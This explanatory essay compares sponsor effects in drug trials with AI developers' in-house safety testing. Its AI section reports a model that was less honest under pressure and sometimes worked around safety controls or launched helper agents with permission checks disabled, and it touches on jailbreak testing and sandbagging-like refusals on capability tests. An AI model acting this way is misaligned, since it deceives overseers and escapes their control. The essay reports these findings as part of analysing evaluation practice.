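# Sponsor effects and commercial incentives in AI developers' safety experiments

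## What a sponsor effect is, and who tests AI models

A sponsor effect is a difference in a study's reported results or conclusions that is due to who paid for it or ran it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where drug companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials. The same drug is often tested in several trials with different funders, so researchers can compare the results. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, the economist Oostrom (2024) made this comparison for psychiatric drugs and called the difference in results a "sponsorship effect".

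Companies that build AI models run safety experiments on their own products and publish the results themselves. They test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, whether it behaves as intended and whether its protections hold. This is first-party evaluation; testing by an outside body is third-party evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Whether such testing favours the developer, as drug trials favour the manufacturer, is a much newer question. The drug trials in Oostrom's data go back to 1969, while the AI evidence covers a few years.

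A drug company must submit its trials to a regulator, which can demand the data and refuse approval. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends three to five controlled trials before it approves an antidepressant. By contrast, an AI developer mostly chooses its own tests and decides for itself what score counts as dangerous.

In the United States, AI developers have so far only promised to accept outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but the auditors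 have no deadline for finishing. California and the European Union have binding laws. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Even under these laws, developers write much of the test themselves. Anthropic complies with both sets of rules through a framework that it wrote, including the risk thresholds.

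Most of the trials that Oostrom compared took place after regulators had approved the drug, when companies run trials partly to produce marketing material. The best evidence on sponsor effects therefore comes largely from trials in which the regulator's veto mattered less, which weakens the contrast with medicine.

### Fraud, error and conflicts of interest

In 1993 the drug company Wyeth introduced an antidepressant, Effexor, and over the next decade and a half it paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All the trials compared the same two drugs on the same standard outcomes, and all were double-blind, meaning neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

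With only seventeen trials, a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would turn up by chance about one time in eight if funding made no difference. Oostrom then made the same kind of comparison across trials of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial, if an author worked for the company, or if the authors had declared an interest in it.

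Oostrom's measure is narrower than the definition at the start of this section because it holds the drug and its rivals fixed. It therefore leaves out any advantage a company gains by testing its product against a weak comparator (the drug, dose or placebo that the product is compared with). Oostrom finds that companies do pick worse comparison drugs. They also tend to test drugs that work better, which is not bias. A raw count of favourable results in company trials and other trials doesn't separate the effect of worse comparators from the effect of better drugs.

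Research can favour its funders without fraud. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* summarises a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies. Manufacturers' studies had more favourable results than other studies, yet they did no worse on the standard checks for how researchers assigned patients, followed them up and selected outcomes to report, and they did better on blinding. A reader who looked only for sloppy or dishonest methods would have missed the difference. Companies do sometimes conceal risks, though. Oostrom, writing for ProMarket, cites Merck, which hid the raised risk of heart attack and stroke from its painkiller Vioxx.

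Honest error also differs from a sponsor effect, because it does not consistently favor one side. A clerk who enters the wrong dose is as likely to make the sponsor's drug look worse as better, so over many trials such errors roughly cancel out, while a sponsor effect remains. The distinction is less clear when a team rechecks only the results it dislikes, because each correction is honest but the overall result is still biased.

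The Hastings Center's *Conflict of Interest in Biomedical Research and Clinical Practice* defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which professional judgement "risks being compromised by secondary interests". Under this definition, the conflict exists before anyone has collected any data. Such conflicts are common. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* examined 195 drug trials published in 2013 and found that lead investigators had ties to the drug industry in 132 of them. Some people prefer a narrower definition. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the clinical researcher Adrian Hernandez argued that an interest alone does not make a conflict, and that someone has to assess it first.

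On either definition, showing that a conflict exists doesn't show that it changed anything. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-transfer study at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, it emerged that the lead investigator and the university held stakes in a company with an interest in the experiment. Nobody established that these stakes caused the study's irregularities. As the Hastings Center points out, this is hard to prove for any particular researcher, and the evidence shows correlation across studies or whole fields.

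AI developers have this conflict of interest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it structural because the same company pursues capability, speed and market position while judging whether its own system is too risky to release. They also describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. This is a reason to look for a sponsor effect in AI, but not a measurement of one.

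### The numbers used in this literature

A few statistical terms recur in the medical studies. The examples below all come from one invented trial of a depression drug.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | A study in which chance decides who gets which treatment, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck | A computer assigns 100 patients to the drug and 100 to a placebo |
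| Placebo | An inert treatment that looks like the real one | 30 of the 100 placebo patients recover anyway, so the drug has to beat 30 |
| Effect size in standard deviations | The gap between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely patients' scores spread) | The drug group improves by 4 points more, and the standard deviation is 8 points: 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 |
| Relative risk | The chance of an outcome in one group, divided by the chance in the other | 45 of 100 recover on the drug and 30 of 100 on placebo: 0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 1.5 |
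| Odds ratio | The same comparison made with odds (those who recover against those who do not) | 45 to 55 against 30 to 70: 0.82 ÷ 0.43 = 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | A range around an estimate, from a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies | The relative risk of 1.5 has an interval of 1.04 to 2.17 |

An odds ratio of 1.9 sounds more impressive than a relative risk of 1.5, though both describe the same patients. The gap between the two measures grows as the outcome becomes more common, so an odds ratio of 1.9 does not mean "90% more likely". The confidence interval depends heavily on the size of the trial. With 40 patients in each group and the same recovery rates, the interval for the relative risk would run from 0.84 to 2.69, which includes 1, the value at which the drug makes no difference.

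Oostrom's estimate of the sponsor effect is 0.17 standard deviations, which on the invented scale would be a little over one point.

### What developers test, and where they publish it

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a malicious user could do with a model. Anthropic, for instance, asks whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known biological or chemical weapon, a threshold it calls CB-1. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could stand in for the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI has its own scale, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level.

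Behaviour tests, which developers usually call alignment tests, measure whether a model tends to lie, ignore limits or evade oversight. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from internal use, the company also found the model working around safety controls or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled.

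The remaining kind of test checks safeguards, the filters and access rules around a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, so the case for selling it to everyone depends on its filters working. Testers attack them with jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past the protections. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, but how much that result shows depends on how good the attempts were.

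Developers publish the results mainly in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic also issues risk reports on a separate schedule, which cover all of its models together and give an overall judgement of the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel biological or chemical weapons, two of the gravest risks. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself, whereas a drug company cannot revise the FDA's standard of evidence between products.

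Outsiders read developers' system cards closely. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared an earlier card with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to see how far a reader could verify them. It reviewed the reporting and did not test the models.

### One drug trial and one AI test, stage by stage

We can compare one of Wyeth's trials of Effexor against Prozac with a test that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1. The test consisted of two long virology tasks, which measure whether a model can plan how to acquire a dangerous virus from start to finish.

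Someone first has to choose the question. Wyeth chose to compare its drug with the market leader and paid for the comparison. Before approval, the FDA influences the choice by recommending that companies test a new antidepressant against both a placebo and the standard treatment. After approval, a company has more freedom and may choose a commercial question. Merck ran one Vioxx trial with the stated purpose of showing that the drug caused fewer stomach problems than a rival, and its chief scientist classed the trial among marketing studies that were "intellectually redundant". The question behind the virology tasks comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks. Anthropic decided that CB-1 was the danger to look for, and it funds the testing programme.

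The drug company pays for the design of a trial and, usually with the doctors it recruits, decides the dose, the length of the trial and the kind of patient. An ethics committee has to approve the plan, but its job is to protect the patients, and an unfair comparison can still be safe for them. Anthropic developed the virology tasks with three outside organisations, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, but it alone set the threshold, treating a score above 0.80 as notable.

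Doctors at hospitals and clinics run the trial, and the sponsor pays for it. In a depression trial, they have to make a subjective judgement of a patient's mood, and blinding is meant to keep the sponsor's money from influencing it. An in-house AI test has no real equivalent, because the staff who run it know whose model it is. They also control elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model to show what it can do. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score, and on this kind of test a low score is reassuring. To address this, Anthropic took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of its model, which lacked the usual training to refuse. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

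The sponsor of a drug trial can choose which results to publish, where and in what form. If favourable trials are published more often than unfavourable ones, the published record suffers from publication bias. Journals have some say, but only over what a company sends them. An AI developer writes and pays for its own system card and posts it on its own website, without going through a journal. The developer can also change the test. Anthropic recently updated a separate multiple-choice virology test. Its model Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while on the new version Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. Anthropic disclosed both sets of scores and considers the differences too small to matter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the change log in its system card (OpenAI, 2026) shows that by 22 September the company had updated some of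 its alignment evaluations and added the new results in an appendix. Readers know about both changes because the developers disclosed them.

The last step is writing the conclusion. A drug paper's authors, who may be the sponsor's employees or consultants, can word it in ways their data don't support. The Cochrane review found that results and conclusions agreed less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials (2003)* examined whether differences in treatment effects or side effects across 370 trials could explain why industry-funded papers tend to reach conclusions that favour industry. If the drug is not yet approved, the FDA then makes its own judgement, so the authors' wording matters less.

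Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks, above the pass mark on both. Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities, kept the protections it already applied to such models, and judged the remaining risk low but not negligible. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch, but still restricted access to some advanced biology. Outside experts supplied part of the evidence for both conclusions, but Anthropic reached them itself and also decided whether to release the model.

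## How large the sponsor effect is in drug trials

Drug and medical device studies funded by manufacturers report favourable results about 27% more often than studies with other funding, according to *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues. The review combined 75 papers that had each compared these two groups of studies, so it draws on far more than 75 trials.

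| What the reviewers compared | Relative risk, company-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
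| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A relative risk of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independently funded studies find that a treatment works, about 64 of 100 company-funded studies do. The row on harms shows almost nothing, because its confidence interval is so wide that company studies might report favourable safety results anywhere from a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often. The reviewers rated the evidence on harms as very low quality, the evidence on results as moderate and the evidence on conclusions as low.

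The 0.83 is the rate at which conclusions agree with results in company-funded papers, divided by the rate in independent papers. If conclusions agreed with results in 90 of 100 independent papers, they would agree in about 75 of 100 company-funded ones.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard risk-of-bias assessments can't explain the gap between industry-sponsored studies and others. Their search for studies ended in 2015, but *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, still relies on their risk ratio of 1.34 for favorable conclusions.

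The bigger limitation is that the reviewers counted favourable studies, which doesn't show how much better a drug looks when its maker pays for the study. Nineteen of the papers had data on that, but in forms too different to combine.

An older study suggests that much of the sponsor effect is in trials' conclusions. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* took 370 trials from 25 meta-analyses (analyses that pool several trials of the same question) and recorded whether each trial's authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice. They did so in 16% of trials with non-profit funding, 35% with mixed funding, 51% with for-profit funding, and 30% of those that reported no funding source.

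The gap between 16% and 51% is an odds ratio of about 5.5. Company-funded drugs may have worked better or had fewer side effects, but the odds ratio was still 5.3, with an interval of 2.0 to 14.4, after the researchers adjusted for both and for the comparator, trial quality and trial size. Authors with company funding were therefore more likely to recommend the drug on similar evidence. The adjustment takes each trial's results as given, so the 5.3 excludes any influence sponsors had on the results themselves.

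In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined the 600 most cited clinical trials from those years. Of the 409 with industry funding, 364 (89%) reached a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's treatment. This is the most striking percentage in the research on drug trials, but also the least informative about bias. There is no comparison group, because a trial without a company's product can't favour a company. Researchers may also cite successes more than failures. And the team counted a trial as favourable even if the treatment worked in only one subgroup of patients.

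The closest thing to a control is the group of trials that a company funded jointly with someone else. Of these, 80.2% favoured the sponsor, compared with 92.1% of trials that industry funded alone. Some of this gap may come from the disease being treated, because trials of COVID-19 treatments favoured the sponsor less often than other trials did and were less often funded by industry alone. Siena and colleagues write that their results "do not necessarily prove industry bias".

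### Better drugs or biased trials

If a company tests ten drugs in the laboratory and pays for large trials of only the two that look best, most of its trials will succeed even if nobody biases them. A university that tests unpromising drugs no company wants will report more failures. Comparing the two sets of trials would make company money seem to produce good results. This is confounding, in which funding is associated with another factor, here the quality of the drug, that affects the result on its own. A weak comparator can mislead in the same way.

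Two teams ran into this problem with statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, and came to opposite conclusions from overlapping sets of trials.

In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) collected 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug, usually another statin. They called the newer statin the test drug. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, the odds of a significant result favouring the test drug were about 20 times higher when its maker funded the trial than when it didn't, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times higher.

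These odds ratios are huge, and the data rule out a trivial association, but its size is very uncertain. The interval runs from 4.4 to 93 for results and from 7 to 168 for conclusions. Suppose that results favor the test drug in 20% of trials its maker doesn't fund. An odds ratio of 20 would raise that to 83% in trials the maker does fund. The figure would be 52% at the bottom of the interval for results and 96% at the top.

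When the team compared all industry-funded trials with the rest, they found no clear gap in results or conclusions. That makes sense if each company's trials lean towards its own drug, because the industry group includes trials from the makers of both drugs and the leanings partly cancel. Sorting trials only into "industry" and "other" can hide an effect that is plain when they are grouped by the company that paid.

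Bero and colleagues found an association between a trial's sponsor and its results, but they did not show that sponsors had distorted the trials. They cite an earlier review of 42 statin trials, almost all of which compared unequal doses, and a higher dose of a statin lowers cholesterol more. Over a third of their own 192 trials disclosed no funder, but by their calculation, hidden funding would explain away the association only if nearly all of those trials had been funded by the company whose drug the results did not favor.

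Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, took dose into account. They used 183 statin trials, 146 with industry funding and 37 without, and measured how far LDL cholesterol fell. They estimated the effect of each statin at each dose using network meta-analysis, which links trials through the treatments they share. For example, if one trial compares drug A with a placebo and another compares drug B with a placebo, the two give an indirect estimate of A against B. They then tested whether a statin appeared to lower LDL more when its own maker funded the trial.

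Naci and colleagues found no sponsor effect. The average difference was 1.77 mg/dL, with an interval from about 11 mg/dL in one direction to nearly 8 in the other. They concluded that real differences between drugs and doses explain the earlier findings.

Judging from the width of the interval, the analysis had at least an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if it was about 13 mg/dL or larger (an LDL reading of 160 counts as high). The team admits that the test had low power, but argues that the null result is sound because estimates for the same statin at the same dose were similar in the two groups of trials. That similarity is decent evidence against a large bias, but it does little to rule out a small one.

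Bero's and Naci's teams can both be right. AstraZeneca funded every head-to-head trial between its own rosuvastatin and Pfizer's older atorvastatin. If rosuvastatin does lower cholesterol more at the doses in those trials, accurate measurements will repeatedly favor AstraZeneca's drug. Bero's odds ratio would then be enormous, while Naci's bias estimate would be zero. LDL cholesterol is also a laboratory reading, which leaves a hopeful investigator little room for interpretation, much less than a psychiatrist has when rating a depressed patient.

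### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom's method removes much of this confounding by comparing a drug only with itself. Effexor, for instance, beat Prozac in 86% of the trials that Wyeth alone funded and in 33% of the others. The comparison works even if Effexor is the better drug, because it should then win in both groups.

However, counting wins is crude, and the trials differed in more than their funding. One studied outpatients in Portugal, another inpatients in France, and another started patients on a higher dose of Effexor. Oostrom therefore measures the size of the effect across many drugs.

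In placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine, another antidepressant, that were sponsored by its maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The sponsor effect for this pairing is the difference between the two leads, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo response matters because patients on placebo also responded more often in the sponsored trials.

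Oostrom repeated the calculation for every combination of drugs that had trials with and without the maker's involvement. The sponsor effect was positive in 31 of 42 combinations. To get a single estimate she fitted a regression, which in outline is:

y = α + β·Sponsor + γ·X + G + ε

Each observation is one arm of a trial, meaning the group of patients on one drug. The terms are:

- y is how well the arm did compared with the placebo arm, or with the weakest arm if there was no placebo. For antidepressants the underlying measure is the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks.
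- Sponsor is 1 if the drug's maker had a stake in the trial and 0 if it didn't. β is the sponsor effect.
- X stands for the year of publication and the rating scale, and γ for their influence.
- G is a separate constant for each drug in each pairing. Paroxetine against placebo has one constant, and paroxetine against Effexor has another.
- α is the overall starting level, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

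G controls for everything fixed about a drug and its rival, including how good each one is, so the estimate of β comes from comparing trials of the same pairing under different sponsors.

Oostrom used 509 published trials with 1,215 arms to estimate the sponsor effect, β, at 0.17 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. That is about 49% of the average arm's score of 0.35, so she describes a sponsored drug as looking 49% more effective.

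The standard deviation here is the spread across trial arms, not across patients, so 0.17 can't be converted into points on a patient's depression scale as an ordinary effect size could. The 49% is relative to an average lead of 0.35, which includes the placebo or weakest arms that score zero by construction. Without those arms, the average lead roughly doubles and the sponsor effect is closer to a quarter of it.

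A shift of this size still changes which drug comes out ahead. When its maker was involved, a drug was 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, against a base rate of 24%, and 28 points more likely to be the best drug in its trial, against a base rate of 39%. Many trials are close, so a modest shift is enough to change the result in a good number of them. This helps explain why the gaps are larger in studies that count wins than in studies that measure effects.

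### Checking the estimate

The method assumes that sponsored and unsponsored trials of a pairing are otherwise equivalent tests of the drug. They may not be, because within a pairing, sponsored trials came about four years earlier. Drugs win approval partly through good early results, and some of those results are luck, so later trials give weaker results that are closer to the drug's true effect. That decline could be mistaken for a sponsor effect.

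Companies might also recruit different patients, which could bias the estimate. Oostrom found that patients in sponsored trials were slightly older, but she found no detectable difference between sponsored and other trials in size, length, dose, severity of illness, dropout rate or share of women. She re-ran the regression to address each concern.

| Version of the analysis | Sponsor effect, in standard deviations |
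|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.171 |
| Allowing for the order of trials within a pairing | 0.160 |
| Allowing for years since the drug's approval | 0.135 |
| Only trials published after approval | 0.145 |
| Leaving out trials whose only link to the company is a conflict-of-interest statement | 0.147 |
| Allowing for trial and patient characteristics | 0.163 |
| Comparing only arms with the same dose and similar age, sex and severity | 0.194 |
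| Giving each arm weight according to its number of patients | 0.100 |

Timing accounts for perhaps a fifth of the effect, and the measured patient characteristics account for almost none. Giving large trials more weight reduces the effect by about 40% (last row), so small trials must contribute much of it. A doctor who relies mainly on the biggest trials should probably expect a smaller distortion than the headline figure.

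A regression can't adjust for differences between trials that nobody recorded. Oostrom mentions patients' willingness to keep taking the drug, their other illnesses and how closely staff monitored them. A company with a bigger budget might run trials that differ in any of these ways.

The estimate also varies by type of trial. It was 0.270 in trials against placebo and 0.124 in trials against another active drug, though each is about half of the average score in its group. It was 0.215 for antidepressants and 0.092 for antipsychotics. The interval for antipsychotics ran from about −0.03 to 0.21, which is consistent with both no effect and the overall estimate of 0.17, so the evidence for a sponsor effect comes mostly from the antidepressant trials.

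Oostrom estimated a sponsor effect of 0.250 using only differences between companies, against 0.159 for pairings with at least one unsponsored trial. The first estimate should be larger if company A's trials favor drug A and company B's favor drug B, because their results would then differ more from each other than from a neutral trial's. The two estimates are too imprecise to prove this, but the pattern matches the one in the statin trials.

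### Dividing the effect between design and publication

Oostrom then tried to find the stage at which the effect arises. To test trial design, she predicted how well each arm should do from its dose, length, size and dropout rate and from its patients' age, sex and severity of illness. If sponsors were choosing favourable conditions, their arms would have better predicted results, but the predicted advantage was only 0.006 standard deviations, or 4% of the sponsor effect.

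The 4% estimate has an interval of −38% to 45%, so design could still account for nearly half of the sponsor effect. The calculation also excludes the choice of comparator, as Oostrom's measure always does.

To test the role of publication, she added the 77 unpublished trials in her data. Counting each once cut the sponsor effect by 20%. Many more unpublished trials must exist, because her data held results for only 23% of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. That suggests about four trials for every one she could see. Applying that ratio to only the unpublished trials cut the effect by about 50%, and applying it to the whole sample cut the effect by about 90%.

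Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the sponsor effect. She may well be right, but the 90% figure is a rough calculation. She counted each of the 77 trials nineteen times, assuming that unseen trials resemble the few that have been seen. Of the three figures, only the 20% is based entirely on trials she could examine.

### Matched comparisons across medicine

Psychiatric drugs could be a special case. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) looked across medicine, comparing commercially funded trials with other trials in the same meta-analysis. Such trials usually test similar treatments for the same condition, so the comparison removes a good deal of confounding, though less than Oostrom's exact pairings do.

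The team pooled eight studies of this kind, covering 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. They reported a ratio of odds ratios, which is the odds ratio in commercial trials divided by the odds ratio in the other trials. A value below 1 means that commercial trials exaggerate the benefit. For example, if independent trials of a drug found an odds ratio of 0.70 for death and the ratio of odds ratios was 0.88, commercial trials of the same drug would find an odds ratio of about 0.62.

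Overall the ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), so there was no clear sponsor effect. But the ratio differed with what the eight studies measured. It was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in those that recorded only whether a company had paid, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of 12%, in those that assessed whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial. The team had planned this split in advance, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifty.

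Paying for a trial may do little harm unless the company is also involved in it. If so, that would matter a great deal when choosing safeguards. But the evidence is a comparison between groups of studies that may differ in other ways, and Nejstgaard and colleagues call for confirmation.

Some of it may come from COMFIT, a larger project that has assembled 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses, which Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. A preliminary figure, from a single dataset that supplies about a fifth of the trials, is 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. Like the 1.06, this figure is for commercial funding as such, but it suggests exaggeration, so we can't yet conclude that only direct influence matters. More than a third of the COMFIT trials reported no funding source.

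An exaggeration of 10% or 12% is far smaller than an odds ratio of 5 or 20 would suggest. Those odds ratios measure which drug comes out ahead and what authors recommend, and much of the confounding hasn't been removed. When researchers compare similar trials and measure the size of the benefit, the sponsor effect shrinks, and in some analyses they can't detect it.

### Fields where researchers found no effect

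Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues (2013), in *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics (live bacteria) or prebiotics (ingredients that feed gut bacteria). They found no significant association between funding and the trials' overall conclusions.

Their numbers look rather different from that summary. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 (64%) with non-industry funding. The relative risk is 1.26, close to the 1.34 that Lundh and colleagues found across medicine, but with only 11 trials in one group, the confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.0. The difference would have been significant on a standard test only if at least 37 of the 40 industry trials had reached positive conclusions. The study could easily have missed a sponsor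 effect of the usual size.

The null result had a few exceptions. Industry-funded trials more often reported that the formula reduced antibiotic use. They also more often drew positive conclusions about weight gain, in 14 of 37 trials compared with none of the 7 non-industry trials that measured it. Only 2 of those 37 found a significant difference in weight gain, but the positive conclusions aren't necessarily misleading, because a formula maker may only want to show that babies grow normally. Mugambi and colleagues also tested dozens of outcomes, so a few would be statistically significant by chance.

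Ear, nose and throat surgery may be another exception. *Clinical trials in otology and neurotology* cites two studies of randomised trials in that specialty, and neither found that industry-funded trials reported more positive results for the experimental treatment.

In animal research on statins, the effect ran the other way. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports a pooled benefit of 1.99 in studies without industry money and 0.73 in studies funded by industry alone. Only three studies were funded by industry alone, but twelve with mixed funding gave a similar figure of 0.67. The reason may be that a company can waste millions on human trials if its animal results overstate a drug's benefit, while an academic laboratory gains a publication from a large effect.

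## How study design can favour the sponsor

The design of a drug trial can favour its sponsor before the first patient enrols, through the choice of rival drug, doses, patients, trial length or measure of success.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) looked for design choices that could favour the sponsor in trials comparing newer antipsychotics with each other. They found 42 reports, 33 of them on trials funded by drug companies. Two doctors read 30 of the abstracts from the company-funded trials, with drug names and doses masked, and judged which drug had the better overall result. In 27 of the 30, they picked the sponsor's drug.

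The doctors' six-point scale had no midpoint, so a near-tie counted as a win for whichever drug the abstract credited with some minor advantage. The 90% figure therefore partly reflects how authors wrote up their trials. It is harder to explain away the fact that trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker had paid. Of the 21 reports that the team sorted by drug pair and sponsor, all but three favoured the sponsor's drug. In the statin trials, a company's drug might have won because it really was better, but that can't explain the contradictory results here, since olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone.

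### Dose, patients and the definition of success

Dose was the clearest problem. A rival drug looks unsafe if patients get too much of it and weak if they get too little. By the mid-1990s researchers had evidence that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more side effects without extra benefit. Its maker, Janssen, used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials. Competitors consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Some trials also set a minimum of 4 mg, so doctors couldn't go lower when a patient had side effects. Trials of olanzapine often had the opposite problem. Several capped it at 15 mg a day, although Heres and colleagues regard 20 mg as the most effective dose.

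A short trial can favour a drug that reaches an effective dose quickly. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone in steps, but they can start olanzapine at full strength. In a trial of only a few weeks, patients on olanzapine therefore spend more of the time on an effective dose. Over a year, this difference would hardly matter.

The choice of patients can put an older drug at a disadvantage. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when companies began testing newer drugs against it, so some of the patients had probably already taken it without success. Those patients would probably do badly on risperidone again, but they would be taking the new drug for the first time. Trial reports seldom stated that such patients were excluded.

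A company can also choose an outcome on which its drug will almost certainly do better, such as weight gain when its drug causes little and the rival drug is known for causing a lot. The result is true, and patients may care about it, but it doesn't show which drug treats schizophrenia better.

The threshold for success can also favour the sponsor. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a drug isn't much worse than its rival, so someone has to decide how much worse is acceptable. In two of the antipsychotic trials, the sponsor's drug could pass by keeping just over 60% of the rival's effect. If the rival improved patients' scores by 20 points, the trial only had to rule out an improvement below about 12 points for the sponsor's drug. A drug with a true effect of 15 points could pass, given enough patients.

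A trial's declared aim also affects whether later reviewers count its result as positive or negative. In *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source*, Van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2013) proposed that a finding that two drugs are equally effective should count as positive if the trial set out to show equivalence, but negative if it set out to show that one drug was superior.

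Heres and colleagues stress that they have no proof that any of these choices changed a result. Proof would require rerunning the trial with the suspect feature corrected. They found most of the problems subtle and saw no attempt to mislead. To address the dosing problem, they suggest asking the rival drug's manufacturer what dose it would recommend.

### Why Oostrom found so little effect of design

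Study design can favour the sponsor, even though Oostrom attributed only 4% of her sponsor effect to trial design. Her method holds the rival drug fixed, so it leaves out any advantage companies gain by choosing weak rivals, which partly explains the low figure.

This doesn't fully settle the matter, because the contradictory antipsychotic trials also compared the same pairs of drugs. Neither Lilly nor Janssen could gain from its choice of rival in a trial of olanzapine against risperidone, so something else must explain those results. Oostrom's calculation left out how quickly doctors raised the dose and whether patients had already tried the rival drug without success, and her 4% is very uncertain. The two doctors rated abstracts, so selective publication and flattering write-ups must account for some of their 90%.

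Study design most likely helps sponsors mainly through the choice of rival to compare against, with publication and wording explaining much of the rest of their advantage. Neither study directly measured how much each factor contributes.

### The insensitive rat

Bisphenol A is used in plastic products such as baby bottles and acts like a weak form of the hormone oestrogen. Among government and industry experiments on animals and tissues, 153 had found adverse effects and 14 had not, according to Phys.org's *Study: BPA research might have been bias* (2007). Chemical companies had paid for most of the 14.

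*The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge, 2020) recounts how some industry-funded researchers used a strain of rat that is insensitive to oestrogen. If a chemical does harm by acting like oestrogen, these rats may stay healthy even if it is dangerous to people, so the researchers can measure everything accurately and still learn very little about the chemical's safety.

Toxicologists dispute the facts of this case. Tyl, who directed some of the criticised studies, defended the use of official testing guidelines in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* rejects the charge of insensitivity, arguing that the strains do respond to oestrogens. It adds that other teams, using more animals, couldn't reproduce one laboratory's finding of enlarged prostates in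 mice.

A positive control can settle this kind of argument. Researchers give oestrogen itself to another group of the same kind of animal, and if it has no effect on them either, the experiment couldn't have detected the harm.

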